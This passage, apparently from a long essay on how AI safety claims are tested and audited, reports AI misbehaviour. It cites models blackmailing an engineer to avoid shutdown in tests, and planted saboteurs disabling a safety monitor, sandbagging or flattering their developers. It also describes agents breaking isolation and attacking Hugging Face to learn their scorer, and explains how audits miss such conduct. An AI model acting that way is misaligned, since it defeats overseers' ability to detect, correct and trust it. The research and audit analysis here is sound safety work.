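| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
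| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% | about 300 |

A developer who sees no successes in 1,000 attempts can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.3%. Users of a popular model could easily make a million attempts, and at a rate of 0.3%, about 3,000 of them would succeed. A single success in the 1,000 attempts would have proved that the model has the ability, but would have raised the upper limit only to about 0.47%.

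In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead start with the highest success rate that a policy can tolerate and work out what evidence would show that a model is below it. For a threshold of 1%, the formula above requires 299 attempts without a success. A developer who makes only 100 attempts can't clear any model at that threshold, however harmless, because even with no successes the upper limit is 2.95%. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support the accompanying claims that a capability was absent.

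Statistical power here means the chance that the test clears a model whose true rate is below the 1% threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1% gets through 299 attempts without a success 74% of the time, while a model exactly at the threshold does so 5% of the time. A pass is therefore about 15 times as likely for the first model as for the second. But a model with a rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. Developers who want to clear such models need more attempts and a rule that allows a few successes.

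The paper also suggests that testers check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough either way, which takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average if the ability is absent. Testing for ten dangers separately, with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model on each, carries the same 40% risk of at least one false pass as rerunning one test ten times. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by ten, which raises the requirement for each danger from 299 clean attempts to 528.

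All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. Trying 50 tasks 20 times each gives 1,000 attempts, but if the model consistently fails the same tasks, the repeats add little information. The upper limit on the share of such tasks it can do is then closer to 3/50, or 6%, than to 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

### When the test misses the model's best effort

The 0.3% limit applies only to the conditions of the test. If testers use simple prompts and a criminal later connects the model to better tools, the success rate could be much higher. More attempts with simple prompts would not have revealed this. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model's best performance.

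Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built models with hidden abilities to test methods of eliciting them. The models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which raised the score on at least one test by ten percentage points or more. Clever prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training the model on a single correct answer from the same test did so every time.

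A test result is also a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the testing firm Apollo Research, reports that the firm's joint research with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

Developers can allow for weak elicitation by leaving a margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2, released in 2019, as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But it is hard to be sure that no future software built around a model will make it dangerous, so a developer who argues that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe has to show that it falls well short of the danger level. This gets harder as models improve. *Safety Cases* rates the argument as weak for more advanced systems, because an AI that could automate half of all mental work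 would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The developer of such a system has to rely on safeguards instead.

### Training towards the test

A developer can also make a test less informative by training a model on similar material, even with the best intentions. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how this happened at Anthropic. Their tests put a model into a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests, and the researchers tried several kinds of extra training to reduce this:

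| Extra training | Amount of text | Failure rate on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with examples of good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

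Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test nearly eliminated the failures, but it did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits. Training on the advice data, which looked much less like the test, produced the same test score and the best result of the experimental models on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas before release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

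A score of 1% could therefore come from a model that behaves better in general or from one that has only learned to handle this type of dilemma. Before the training, a low score would have favoured the first explanation. After it, both kinds of model score low, so a pass is weaker evidence of better general behaviour, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. They say Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on these dilemmas.

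Luck and colleagues' cheating models passed audits because the provider knew the questions in advance. Anthropic's researchers were trying to fix a real fault, but anyone who saw only the final score would be misled in the same way. A system card is much more useful if it states whether the training data resembled the test and gives results from tests that the training team did not use.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

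Anthropic's risk report on sabotage relies partly on audits that its staff carry out before each release. To test whether such audits would catch a bad model, researchers have planted flaws themselves, as GAO did when it tested Energy Star.

In a 2025 game, teams searched for a hidden objective in a model trained to exploit errors in how it was scored. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, used their password-locked models for a game about "sandbagging" (concealing an ability during tests). In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained models to sabotage Anthropic's work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. *AuditBench* also reports the result of the 2025 game.

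| Audit | Planted flaw | Who looked, and with what access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 game | A hidden objective in one model | Four teams who did not know the objective | Three teams found it |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Sandbagging in two of five models | Three or four people with 160 person-hours, who could prompt the models and study their internal activity | One of five models classified correctly |
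| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same | The same team with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models | Two of five classified correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage in three of five models | One person with an automated auditor and a two-hour limit | All five classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One of 14 behaviours in each model | An AI agent that could only chat with the model | Found in 35.5% of runs |
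| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same | The same agent with the best extra tool | Found in 58.0% of runs |

Treutlein and colleagues got their perfect score in the easiest game, because they had not trained the saboteurs to hide. One model, when asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, responded by making the monitor's detection functions return nothing. The score also covers only three saboteurs. By the same formula as before, no misses in three attempts is compatible with a false-pass rate of up to 63%.

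Even so, the automated auditor on its own identified only one of the three. It had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but those warnings were lost when it summarised about 2,100 conversations into a report and a set of average scores. A reader of that summary would not have known that the audit had detected their sabotage. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

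Concealment made the task far harder for Taylor and colleagues' auditors. The people who built the models had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. They had also given harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to provoke false alarms. In the first phase, the auditors flagged all three harmless models but only one of the two sandbaggers.

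When the auditors were allowed to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, because its scores rose sharply after it saw one correct answer. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a jump in scores did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it. They also note that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

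*AuditBench* has enough models to show how much an audit's success depends on the way the researchers planted the flaw. Across all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned them from written descriptions. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned them from example conversations, followed by training that penalised confessions. An auditor who practised only on the easiest group would be badly overconfident about the hardest, and nobody knows which group a model whose flaw arose naturally would resemble.

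Tools that read the models' internal activity had more access but did worse overall than the best tools that used only the models' text. One planted behaviour was especially hard for an auditor to detect, because the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting with the model. On some models with this behaviour, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, which produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

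Even the 58% overstates detection, since the agent had ten guesses per run and only one had to be right. The false-alarm rate can't be calculated from these figures because every model in the set had a planted flaw.

Developers also increasingly use AI to do the safety research that their reports cite, and flaws in that research may be even harder to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had an expert spoil some experiments and asked 25 people to audit the records. The auditors fully identified the planted faults 17% of the time, while the best AI auditor identified 32% of them. At one cut-off, the human auditors flagged 51% of the spoiled experiments and 31% of the honest ones. A clean verdict therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (69% of honest experiments passed, compared with 49% of spoiled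 ones), slightly below the upper limit for a passing pollution reading under Gujarat's old system.

### Reports that came out badly

A developer's reports are more credible if some of them contain bad news. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which were stricter than those it had applied to any earlier model. These safeguards aim to prevent theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but wrote that it "could not rule out the need".

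Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's rules require the stricter level of protection if a model reaches the danger threshold, or if the company has not determined that the model is far enough below it. An inconclusive test therefore counts as a failure, like a certificate check that fails closed. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that Google and OpenAI have also warned that they could not rule out certain dangerous abilities in their models.

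The rule did not prevent Anthropic from releasing the model after an inconclusive result. The result instead changed the safety claim from "the model can't do this" to "our safeguards will stop it", and the new claim needs its own evidence. Anthropic also decides how far below the threshold is far enough.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not realised this was happening.

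OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the conditions:

- Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days.
- OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem.
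- The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly.
- They could not put questions to the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers had no access either.
- OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

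The investigators had so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. It often took the attacking agents' point of view, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously.

To check whether they had most of the records, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check, although OpenAI supplied both the copy of the message board and the transcripts.

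METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also depends on developers' cooperation, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants' fees. METR admits that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

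OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page outside report. The outside investigators had not seen that account or checked its claims, so neither report confirms the other. The attack was already public by then, so the outside report is good evidence that OpenAI will let others describe a known failure, but weaker evidence that it would disclose one nobody else had noticed.

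The testing reported in a system card would probably not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Outside testers have usually examined the finished model shortly before release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack arose much earlier, during development.

### Safety cases and defeaters

Some developers now present their reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. A defeater is a reason the argument could fail even if the evidence is genuine.

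Google DeepMind wrote a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to show that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) outlines the argument. A model would need to be as stealthy as the most capable humans and understand its own situation well to cause such harm. Tests on proxy tasks indicate that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. The reviewers praise the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its defeaters.

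An argument of this form fails only if both findings are wrong, so its strength depends on whether their errors are independent. If each finding has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if the errors are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if the same weakness in the tests could cause both errors.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a safety case that builds on Google DeepMind's. One defeater is that two of the claims about inability rest on the same proxy method instead of on independent evaluations. Another is that a model might use strategies no human would, so a comparison with human ability could understate the risk. A third, which the table marks as open and of high importance, is that extra tools and memory could make a model stealthier than the version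 the developer tested.

The new case relies mostly on controls, and it states that many of these defeaters would be fatal to an argument from inability alone. It also states that an open defeater shows where the case needs more evidence, not that the case will fail. That is fair, but it gives the reader no rule for how many open defeaters are too many. Publishing the list lets critics add to it and later check which entries the developer has answered. But the list makes the safety case fail visibly only if someone has decided in advance which open entries would block a release.

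The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and missed serious dangers.

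People who start from that assumption will write a favourable safety case for a dangerous aircraft as readily as for a safe one, so the false-pass rate is close to 100%. The 30 years of flying were some evidence of safety, but they only put an upper limit on how often such a fire was likely to happen, and that limit was above zero. An AI developer who argued that a new model must be safe because the last one caused no known disaster would have an even weaker case, since the new model can do things that the old one couldn't.

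### Cost, speed and secrecy

Developers can reasonably reply that the statistics require more testing than they can do. Showing that a success rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, ten times as many as for 1%. That is manageable with multiple-choice questions, but not with the most realistic tests, in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help. This is a good reason for a developer to make a more modest claim, such as "no successes in 40 attempts, so the rate could still be as high as 7%", but it doesn't justify claiming that the ability is absent.

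A model can also improve between tests, and Google DeepMind says that evaluations can't run constantly in practice. Developers therefore set the pass mark below the danger threshold, leaving a buffer measured in months or in the computing power used for training. The buffer protects people only if the model's abilities grow no faster than the developer expects and the developer retests before the buffer runs out.

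Developers have a strong argument for secrecy where publication would itself be dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system "could be sensitive to share". Publishing the prompts behind a biological weapons test, for example, would help the people the test is supposed to guard against. But the developer can still publish the number of attempts and successes, or let an outsider see the prompts in private. Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse. It was the reason OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 of the more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning in its private report, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others.

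OpenAI has since agreed to let outsiders work inside the company for longer. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research and two other groups, and provides for agreed scopes, a secure workplace and waiting periods before publication. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Apollo Research's six-person team still has the right to disclose the limits it worked under, so readers should be able to tell whether it looked for a problem and found none or lacked the access to look.

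## Third-party audits and certificates for AI products

OpenAI gave evaluators access voluntarily, but New York City made an outside audit compulsory for one kind of AI product, software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024).

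### New York's audits of hiring software

The law bars employers from using such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or staff have received the required notices. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different races and genders. If a program recommends 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. A tool with a perfect ratio of 1 could still choose unsuitable people or screen out older applicants, because the audit doesn't have to cover job performance or age.

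The law's wording does not require a particular result. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement, although it may have made a discrimination suit more likely. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, a discretion that *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered". *Null Compliance* found that, of 391 employers, 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. The 373 employers without posted audits may have been breaking the law, but some may have used no hiring software, and others may have decided that their software fell outside the law. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell which of these explanations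 is true.

Fewer than 5% of employers post an audit, so a missing audit is very weak evidence that an employer is breaking the law. Every employer that illegally fails to post an audit is among the 95.4% without one. By Bayes' rule, learning that an employer has no posted audit multiplies the probability of a violation by only 1/0.954, or about 1.05. An applicant who thought there was a 30% chance that an employer was breaking the law this way should raise that to about 31%.

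The audits that employers do post may also make hiring tools look less biased than they are. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which gives a similar posting rate for 267 employers, reports that most of the posted audits met the federal rule of thumb, while other research suggested that many hiring tools do not. The researchers inferred that employers were withholding bad results. A company's lawyers might advise it that breaking the audit law is less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. For example, if half of all tools were biased, and employers posted 20% of the good audits but only 2% of the bad ones, 10 out of 11 posted audits would look good.

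More audits appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, ending up with 44 reports that covered 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff found 17 possible breaches at 32 companies, while the city's consumer department had found only one at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints.

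Timko and Schmidt also report, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, that the department did little proactive checking. Complaints are a poor substitute because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. The department had particular trouble spotting breaches by employers that disclosed no AI use and posted no audit, which are the breaches the law most needed to expose. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

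A small change to the law would require every employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it used no covered tool. A missing document would then be a breach. Some employers would sign falsely, but the city would have a specific claim to investigate.

### What AI certificates assert

Companies that sell AI products to other businesses can also seek broader certificates voluntarily. Three current options make quite different claims.

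ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate means the organisation has a management system, with people responsible for AI risks and procedures for assessing them and correcting problems. It doesn't mean any particular product is safe. A company could find that its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, decide to accept the risk, record the decision properly and keep its certificate.

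AIUC-1 is a certification from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by issuing refunds. It includes technical tests that are repeated every quarter.

In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced an offering that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

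| Certificate | What it asserts | How it could be accurate although the product is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has a system for managing AI | The organisation follows its procedures and accepts a serious risk |
| AIUC-1 | The agent passed specified tests | The agent has a fault that the tests don't cover, or changes after passing |
| AICPA–AIUC offering | The agent passed, and an accountant examined the company's controls | The controls work as described, but neither they nor the tests deal with the fault |

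Quarterly retesting limits how long a certificate can stay in force after its claim becomes false. If an agent is equally likely to become unsafe on any day, the next quarterly test comes 46 days later on average, compared with about six months for a yearly test. If each test has a 50% chance of detecting the fault, the average delay with quarterly testing rises to about 137 days, because the tests miss the fault once on average before detecting it. A fault that the tests don't cover will go undetected however often the agent is retested.

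Detection helps buyers only if a failed test changes what they see. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, provides for yearly checks during a three-year certificate. A certifier should suspend a certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, and withdraw it or narrow its scope if the company doesn't fix the problem. Anyone can ask the certifier whether a particular certificate is still valid, but certifiers don't have to publish the names of applicants they refuse.

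Buyers relying on AIUC-1 similarly need to know what happens after an agent fails a quarterly test. If the certifier suspends the certificate at once and shows the suspension on a public list, the failure is visible. If the company gets a private grace period to repair the agent, buyers keep relying on a false certificate in the meantime. A grace period may still make more agents safe, and TRUSTe used the same argument to defend helping websites comply instead of refusing them. Buyers would need to know how long the grace period lasts.

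A SOC 2 report, unlike a certificate, can contain bad news, because the accountant can list exceptions or give a qualified conclusion. The joint offering could therefore tell a buyer more than AIUC-1 alone, provided that the company shares the whole report and the buyer reads it. (The Delve case is a reminder that the report also has to be genuine.)

Applicants normally pay for certification, so certifiers have the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's pollution auditors had before a central pool paid them. AIUC, as an underwriter, may have an incentive that ordinary certifiers lack, because an insurer that covers the agents it certifies loses money when a bad one passes. That incentive is weak if certification fees far exceed the likely claims, and for harms that the policies don't cover, such as injuries to people who are not the company's customers.

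### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be anything from a few weeks of questioning a chatbot to years of access to a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit of a leading developer justifies.

| Level | Duration and access | Who audits | What the audit should catch | What it can miss |
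|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; auditors can query several versions of a model, switch some safety filters off and read a few internal documents | One organisation or a small team | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to models' internals, samples of training logs, incident records and staff interviews | Accredited organisations, with specialists if needed | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff don't follow | Faults in anything the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
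| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, tests of the computer chips and surprise inspections | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

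Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, but thought that with enough investment from developers and others, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

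The AAL levels describe how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be highly confident, at AAL-3, that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Buyers used to star ratings might easily mistake "AAL-3" for a good grade, so a developer shouldn't be able to advertise the level without also stating the auditor's conclusion.

AAL-1 is a low standard. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust, and the paper acknowledges that some other industries' standards would not count this as an audit.

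At higher levels, auditors look at the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one product can mislead readers about the rest. The public chatbot may be well controlled while employees use a more dangerous internal model. The developer may give the chatbot a new tool or relax a filter after the audit. Combining two safe components may create an unsafe system. Attackers could steal the model's weights through a poorly guarded research system, even if the public service is secure, and then run the model without safeguards.

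Some of the paper's other proposals would turn missing information into a negative result. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, just as a web browser can be set to reject a certificate it can't check. Audit findings should also state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically if those assumptions stop being true. At AAL-3, for example, a certification would degrade whenever the company made a material change.

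### A failed audit and one that never happened

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and developers to work together, and developers may be able to fix faults before the results come out. They also say that developers who now give outsiders private access can substantially influence what the assessment covers and what gets published. Under such an arrangement, the public would see the following:

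| What happened | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| The auditors found nothing serious | A favourable report |
| The auditors found a serious fault and the developer fixed it | A favourable report, which may or may not mention the fault |
| The auditors found a serious fault and the developer blocked publication | Nothing |
| Nobody carried out an audit | Nothing |

Users benefit when a developer fixes a fault before the audit report is published, and a favourable report may then be true. But if the report omits the fault, readers can't judge how well the developer's own checks work, since those checks missed it. It is worse if the developer blocks publication, because it can then look for another auditor and outsiders will never know about the first.

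The paper recommends giving the full report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. It also recommends standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors, and a body that inspects auditors and can revoke their accreditation. These measures would help the board and the regulator spot a failed audit, but other readers would still depend on what the published version included.

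Announcing an audit before it starts would help outsiders notice if its results never appear. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) disclosed on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. If no report follows, outsiders can ask why. Setting a publication date in advance would make it harder for the company to explain away a missing report as a delay.

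Some of the authors have a stake in the growth of AI auditing. Two work at AIUC, and others work at METR and Apollo Research, which assess models. They still openly acknowledge that AAL-1, the only level auditors could offer when the paper was written, is weak.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports much of the short text, which has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

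1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
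4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors in the other three layers, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The phrase "operating as intended" can let weak controls pass, because the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs a filter to stop half of all dangerous requests and it does, an auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended. The external audit would be more demanding if the accord set a minimum standard for the controls, but the companies agreed only to meet regularly to work on standards and best practices.

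The results also go to the board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the results, although the text says the layers together will give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the signatories announced no means of enforcing it. The accord's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as deliberately light-touch and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling it only "a start".

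Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm that helped design a developer's controls could then audit them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks.

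Schellman, whose business the article discloses, would presumably gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Desai's description of the gap is still accurate, since the reported text contains no such definitions. Her interest matters more for the remedy, because accreditation might exclude small research groups that are good at testing models but have never worked as auditors. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and that high costs could shut out smaller developers.

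Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations had proposed a stricter definition of independence in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose how much access they had and the terms of the work. These conditions would not stop an evaluator from being lenient in the hope of being hired again, as happened in Gujarat.

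Anthropic has published its own definition, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is working with METR, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. A consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI could pass Anthropic's test if the developer accounted for a small share of its income, but fail the Forum's if that business was still significant. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

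### Suing over safety statements

A court can penalise a false safety statement after people have relied on it, even if no auditor examined it. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced separate but coordinated lawsuits over Grok, an AI chatbot that also generates images. The defendants are SpaceX, its social media company X Corp. and the two former xAI companies behind Grok. The states allege that the companies told users their products were safe while Grok was producing sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented.

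*Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) describes how Oregon's complaint contrasts the companies' statements with its own allegations. X's rules declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. xAI's terms said it had taken measures to limit undesirable training data and outputs, and a model card for Grok 4 described safeguards meant to refuse requests for child abuse material. In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that he was not aware of any nude images of minors made by Grok, and added, "Literally zero."

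However, Oregon alleges that xAI's whole safety organisation had only two or three people before the company launched its image generator in August 2025. The complaint cites the *Washington Post*, but Robinson notes that the newspaper was describing a narrower AI safety team, and that a handful of senior leaders had other safety duties. Oregon also alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearinghouse in 2025, and that over 90% of them initially produced no results because they lacked user and location details. Both figures match data a US senator had already made public.

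A non-profit estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, but it did not assess how many showed people without their consent. A spokesperson said in response to the lawsuits that the company acts against accounts and notifies law enforcement when users try to defeat its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The states can seek penalties only for wilful violations, up to $25,000 each in Oregon and $2,500 each in Virginia, so the total depends largely on what the courts count as one violation. Ten false statements would cost at most $250,000 in Oregon and $25,000 in Virginia, which is trivial for companies of this size. If the courts counted each of 10,000 misled users as a violation, the limits would be $250 million and $25 million. Oregon wants each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable act to count separately. Both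 states also want court orders that change the companies' conduct and make them give up money they gained from that conduct, and Virginia wants restitution for consumers.

A definite statement is much easier to prove false than a vague one. A single nude image of a minor would refute "literally zero" as a claim about Grok's output, though it would not prove that Musk knew about the image. The claim that xAI took "measures to limit" undesirable outputs could be true even if the measures hardly worked. Companies that fear lawsuits may therefore prefer vague statements, or say nothing.

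Both states also allege that the companies concealed material facts about Grok, so that silence would not be a defence. If that argument succeeds, a developer that knows about a serious fault could be liable for leaving it out of its safety statements. But lawyers might advise New York employers to withhold a bad bias audit, because publishing a fault could help someone sue over the fault itself. Liability encourages disclosure only if a company expects to pay more for hiding a fault than for admitting it.

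## Eight tests of whether an AI attestation could report failure

Buyers can't wait for a court to rule on a safety statement. They need to judge beforehand whether the issuer would have caught a false claim. Such a claim can escape because it is too vague to refute, because the issuer's test is weak, because the issuer doesn't report what it found, or because nobody notices the report. Nine cases show how this happens and what brings it to light:

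| Case | Where false claims escaped | How they passed | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
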